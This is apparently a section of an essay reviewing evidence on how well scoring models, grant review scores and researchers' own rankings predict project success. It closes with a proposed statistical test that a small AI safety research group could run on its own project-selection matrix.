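The Canadian Inventor's Assistance Program did something closer to choosing projects. For a fee, an analyst spent five to seven hours on an inventor's idea and rated 37 features, such as likely profit and development risk, as very good, moderate or critically flawed. The analyst then gave the idea a grade from A (recommended for development) to E (strongly advised to stop), and a group meeting settled the final grade. No formula determined it, but the program in effect used floors, because a critical flaw meant a D or an E. Analysts usually judged the other ideas by roughly adding up their ratings.

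In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Åstebro and Koehler (2007) used telephone surveys of inventors to find out which ideas had ever earned any sales revenue. Of 559 ideas that the program graded between 1989 and 1993, 60 had.

| Grade | Ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% |
| B | 38 | 24% |
| C | 82 | 20% |
| D | 341 | 4% |
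| E | 70 | 1% |

The grades sorted these ideas well. Three-quarters of the successes had a C or better, although 70% of the ideas with those grades still failed.

Åstebro and Koehler also built two additive models from the feature ratings. One imitated the analysts' grades, and the other predicted the outcomes directly. They tested both on 465 later ideas. In the table, a C or better counts as a prediction of success. The percentages need to be compared with those in the last row, which is for a rule that rejects everything.

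| Method | Correct, 1989–1993 | Correct, 1994–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| Model imitating the analysts | 78.2% | 72.0% |
| Model fitted to outcomes | 80.5% | 66.2% |
| Always predicting failure | 89.3% | 91.4% |

The analysts seem to have predicted the later ideas' outcomes more accurately than either model, but this doesn't show that they had better judgement. They had become more pessimistic, giving a D or an E to 84% of ideas, up from 74%. Predicting failure more often raises the percentage of correct predictions when nearly all ideas fail, but it also misses more of the successes. Only 14 of the 40 later successes had a C or better, compared with 45 of the 60 earlier ones. Åstebro and Koehler had also set the models to catch about three-quarters of the successes in the first sample, which lowers overall accuracy when successes are rare.

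Astebro and Elhedhli (2006), in *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, tested a simpler rule that counts each idea's good and bad features separately and makes a forecast from the two counts. The rule matched 91.8% of the experts' correct forecasts and correctly predicted 86.0% of outcomes in a test on later ideas. The 86.0% is higher than either of the analysts' percentages in the table, but the tests may not cover the same ideas, and rejecting every idea might have scored even higher.

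Most of the analysts' skill seems to have gone into rating the features. Given those ratings, the predictions of the model that imitated the analysts matched theirs on 90% of the first 559 ideas. When the predictions differed, the analysts' extra judgement didn't help, since about 10% of the ideas reached the market whether the analyst's prediction or the model's was more optimistic.

Using more features made predictions worse. When Åstebro and Koehler fitted a model to ideas from 1989 to 1992, a version with four features correctly predicted 82.6% of outcomes for 1993, while a version with all 34 usable features correctly predicted 71.9%. The larger model had overfitted to chance patterns in the earlier data. A small group that sets its weights by hand can't overfit in the same way, but the result is still some reason to keep the number of factors small.

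Åstebro and Koehler also describe a study of 51 venture capitalists, who choose young companies to invest in. Their average accuracy was between 17% and 40%, and an equally weighted model of their judgements reached 60%.

Inventions that reached the market usually did so within about a year and a half, and everyone could agree on whether an invention had earned revenue. Safety projects rarely have such clear outcomes. The program's ratings also predicted outcomes less well for the 201 ideas with the most uncertain demand or development, and the analysts didn't lower their expectations enough to account for this. Most safety research would probably fall into this more uncertain group.

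### What company surveys can and can't establish

*Portfolio management for new product development* (Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt, 2001) compared the methods that a large sample of North American firms used to choose research projects, using six measures of performance. Financial methods, such as profit forecasts, were the most popular, followed by strategic methods, bubble diagrams (which plot projects on a chart) and scoring models. Financial methods gave the worst results overall, so scoring models did better than financial methods in this comparison.

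Nobody assigned the methods to firms at random, so we can't conclude that a firm would do better if it switched to a scoring model. A well-run firm may be more likely to try several methods and would have done well with any of them. A firm with weak products may demand strict financial forecasts because it is already in trouble. *New product portfolio management*, an earlier study, covered 205 American companies, but a sample of 2,000 would have left the same doubt.

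A plausible explanation for the result is that early profit forecasts for a new product are often guesses, and a precise calculation based on guesses can mislead more than a rough score. The problem would be worse for a safety research group that tried to calculate the catastrophic risk averted per dollar.

Firms find it hard to select projects even when they have sales figures to learn from. According to *Dynamic Portfolio Management for New Product Development* (2023), members of an industry association rated their own ability to select the right projects and allocate resources to them at 4 out of 10. About 60% of new products approved for launch succeed, but only about 25% of those approved for development do. Choosing a research project is more like approving a product for development.

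### Grant scores and later citations

Grant review provides much larger samples, although reviewers' overall scores aren't weighted sums. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 NIH grants. Among funded grants, those with a score one standard deviation worse tended to earn 15% fewer citations. They also led to 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer later patents.

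Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants in that dataset with a percentile score of 20 or better, roughly the top fifth of applications. Within this range, the scores explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. Given one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the scores would rank the more cited grant first about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grants in the top two percentiles earned significantly more citations than the rest, but 17% of grants with the best possible score earned none.

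The two analyses are compatible, because the first also included some grants with scores worse than the 40th percentile. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that reviewers may be able to recognize the top 2% and the weak proposals, but not to rank those between 2% and 20%, where funders usually have to set the cutoff. It also suggests that reviewers may only appear to recognize the top 2%, because famous applicants may attract both high scores and citations.

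### Why studying only the winners weakens the correlation

Most studies of grant scores can measure results only for projects that were funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain why this makes scores look less useful than they are. In their example, scores on a test for trainee pilots had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The correlation was lower in this group because the test had already excluded many people who would have failed, and the remaining applicants had similar scores.

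If the scores and outcomes follow a roughly normal distribution, the correlation among the selected projects is:

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

Here *r* is the correlation between scores and eventual value among all the projects, and *u* is the standard deviation of the selected projects' scores divided by that of all the scores. If the correlation is 0.4 across a long list of ideas and the top-scoring fifth are selected, *u* is about 0.47 and the correlation among the selected ideas falls to 0.20.

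Grant data are also hard to interpret because agency staff influence which projects are funded and what form they take. Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 applications to NIH from 2007 and 2008, of which 17.4% won funding. About 15% of the winners were funded ahead of applications with better scores, because staff saw value in them that the scores didn't reflect. Staff also negotiated changes to projects before funding them, and the changes in budget and duration were largest for those with the worst scores. A poorly scored grant that later did well may therefore have been an unusual proposal that was improved before the work started.

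A weak correlation among funded grants is therefore poor evidence that scores can't sort a full list of applications. But it is relevant to a group choosing between the last four projects on its list, because their scores fall in a narrow range, as did those of the grants Fang and colleagues studied.

### Following the rejected papers

*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) avoids part of this problem by studying rejected papers. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, publishes reviewers' scores for papers it rejects, and many of those papers later appear elsewhere. Wang took 10,625 of them and asked which ones the conference should have accepted with a few more places.

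When the extra places equalled 1% of the number accepted, the papers with the highest average scores ranked 10.7 percentile points higher by citations than papers chosen by lottery. When they equalled 10%, the advantage was 6.6 points. Choosing papers that had one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did no better than the lottery.

This gives a group some reason to trust an average over one member's enthusiasm. The evidence is also the closest in subject to AI safety, since safety researchers publish at the same conferences. But those reviewers judged finished papers, while the group has to judge work that nobody has done yet. Wang could find later citations for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. The comparison was also between average results, so a lone enthusiast might still be better at spotting the rare paper that changes a field.

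Wang describes a case in which extra government money allowed an NIH institute to fund 165 grant applications that had missed its cutoff. Their citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects that had made the cutoff. The scores may still have been accurate for much weaker applications, which were not funded even with the extra money.

### Why a model can miss the best project

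A low score often reflects a specific reason the project would fail, such as no access to a necessary model. Success is harder to predict from scores, because a project can be important, feasible, neglected and well suited to the team, and still produce a result that nobody uses. The most valuable projects probably also have some quality that the matrix has no column for, such as an unusually good question.

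A simple calculation shows how a useful set of scores can still miss the best project. Suppose a group scores 20 ideas, and the totals have a correlation of 0.4 with the ideas' true value, close to the 0.38 between the Canadian analysts' predictions and the outcomes. Assuming normal distributions, the idea with the highest total would be:

- in the better half of the list about 79% of the time
- the best idea on the list about 17% of the time

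Without the scores, these figures would be 50% and 5%, so the model helps a lot. But if one idea is worth as much as the other 19 combined, the group would miss half of the total value five times out of six. In Sempere's evaluation of Gooen's research, one tool outweighed everything else, which suggests that such gaps can occur. If the group looked more closely at the five ideas with the highest totals, the best idea would be among them about half the time.

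The evidence is mixed on whether scores predict the very best research. Wang cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in which scores were almost useless for predicting which grants would produce a paper in the top tenth by citations (52%, where 50% is chance). *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports better results for conference reviewers. Among 126 ICLR papers, the ten with the highest human scores included five of the 13 most cited, compared with one expected by chance.

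Reviewers may also undervalue research that changes a field's direction. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked at 280 papers that ICLR rejected and then accepted in a later year. They scored practically the same as papers ICLR had never rejected on a measure of how far a paper disrupted later research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that when a medical school had 142 faculty members evaluate 150 research proposals, each standard deviation of extra novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

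Averaging can add to this penalty. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) points out that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so a funder that ranks proposals by average score will tend to pass over them. This doesn't contradict Wang, because an average can choose better papers overall and still miss some of the most original ones.

Chance also strongly affects which papers are accepted. In 2021, the organizers of NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had repeated its review. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), which revisits a similar experiment from 2014, attributes the inconsistency to reviewers'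 subjective scoring.

### What authors know about their own work

People who work on a project may notice things that outside scorers miss. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked researchers who had submitted several papers to the machine learning conference ICML in 2023 to rank their own submissions by quality. The researchers used no criteria or weights. Over the next 16 months, the papers they ranked highest received about 20 citations on average, twice as many as those they ranked lowest.

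The authors' rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did:

| Accepted papers | Average citations, higher group | Average citations, lower group |
|---|---|---|
| Authors' first choice against their last | 27.4 | 13.8 |
| Highest final review score against lowest | 25.6 | 17.6 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant. The most cited paper in the study, with 979 citations, was its authors' first choice but had a lower review score than their other submissions.

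Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were at least one author's first choice, and 14 had the highest initial review score among an author's submissions. The difference is only three papers, and the authors were ranking finished work and may have promoted their favorites more.

Both the authors and the reviewers in the study gave overall verdicts, so it doesn't compare a weighted factor model with judgement. It does suggest that a group should take its members' unaided rankings seriously. These three people would do the work, and a table isn't helping them if it is worse than their unaided ranking at predicting which projects turn out well.

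### How much of this applies to AI safety

Safety research has few outcomes to learn from. A group may finish two projects a year, whereas the Canadian program evaluated more than 13,000 ideas over 24 years. The field also lacks anything like the thousands of benchmark results that researchers used to train language models to predict which method would perform best.

Feedback is also slow, and some of it may never come. If project A shows that written reasoning is unreliable, developers may stop depending on it. If no accident follows, evaluators can't tell whether the project prevented one or none would have happened anyway.

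Researchers can count citations sooner, but citations are a poor substitute. Lindner and Nakamura note that studies with strong, novel results get cited much more than equally relevant studies with small or null results. Project D, a replication, could save other teams months of work by showing that a method fails on larger models, and still attract few citations. Citation counts are also unreliable. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, one set of citation data showed that 57% of 123 papers had no citations by a certain date, while a later set showed 8% for the same date.

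The evidence applies better to some columns than to others. A tractability score is a forecast of whether the project will produce its planned result, which is fairly similar to forecasting whether an invention will reach the market. The group can check neglectedness a year or two later by looking for teams that were already doing the same work. Importance has the largest weight and is the hardest to check.

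### A test that a small group could run

A group can collect its own evidence at little cost if it starts before it knows the results:

1. Before anyone fills in the table, each member privately predicts how good each project's results will be, from 0 to 10. This is the unaided ranking.
2. The group scores the projects as usual and saves a dated copy of the individual scores, the weights and the totals.
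3. It writes down what the grades will mean. A 0 might mean that nobody outside the group could use the result, a 5 that another team built on it, and an 8 that a developer changed a test or a training method because of it.
4. Six months after each project ends, and again after two years, two people who haven't seen the predictions or the totals grade the result.
5. The group calculates how closely the totals follow the grades, and how closely the unaided predictions do.

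Predicting a grade for each project works better than only ranking the candidates, because the group can then compare projects from different years. Ranks don't allow this comparison, since the second-ranked project in a strong year may be better than the top-ranked project in a weak year.

Like grant researchers, the group can grade only the projects it carries out, so if it chooses D, it won't learn how C would have gone. It can reduce this problem by grading rejected ideas that other teams later pursue. It could also spend a week each year on an idea drawn at random from the lower half of its list. If the scores predict well, most of those ideas should give disappointing results.

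The number of projects needed depends on how closely the totals follow the grades. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none, a standard approximation is:

projects = 3 + (2.8 / *z*)², where *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

| Correlation between totals and grades | Completed projects needed |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 20 |
| 0.4 | about 47 |
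| 0.2 | about 194 |

Detecting a correlation of 0.38, the Canadian result, would take about 52 projects. The last row may be more realistic for a group that only carries out its top choices, because selection can halve the correlation. Unreliable grades also increase the number of projects needed. If half of the variation in grades is noise, a true correlation of 0.4 will look like 0.28, and the group will need about 96 projects instead of 47.

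Showing that the model predicts better than unaided judgement is harder still, because the two will often agree. Suppose the totals correlate at 0.4 with the grades, the unaided predictions correlate at 0.2 with the grades, and the totals and predictions correlate at 0.5 with each other. The group would need roughly 175 projects to detect the difference.

A group that finishes two projects a year would need more than 23 years to complete even 47. Ten such groups that used the same form and shared their records could reach 47 in under two and a half years and 175 in about nine. A single group could go faster by scoring two-week pilots, since it might finish 20 a year. It could use the pilots to test whether the scores predict early progress, but would learn much less from them about importance.

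Ten projects are enough for a useful check on tractability scores. Suppose the group completes ten projects that each scored 8, which on the anchored scale means an 80% chance of the planned result. If the 8s were accurate and the projects independent, five or fewer would succeed only about 3% of the time. If the group saw a result that low, it could start giving fewer 8s without waiting to learn whether its whole model works.
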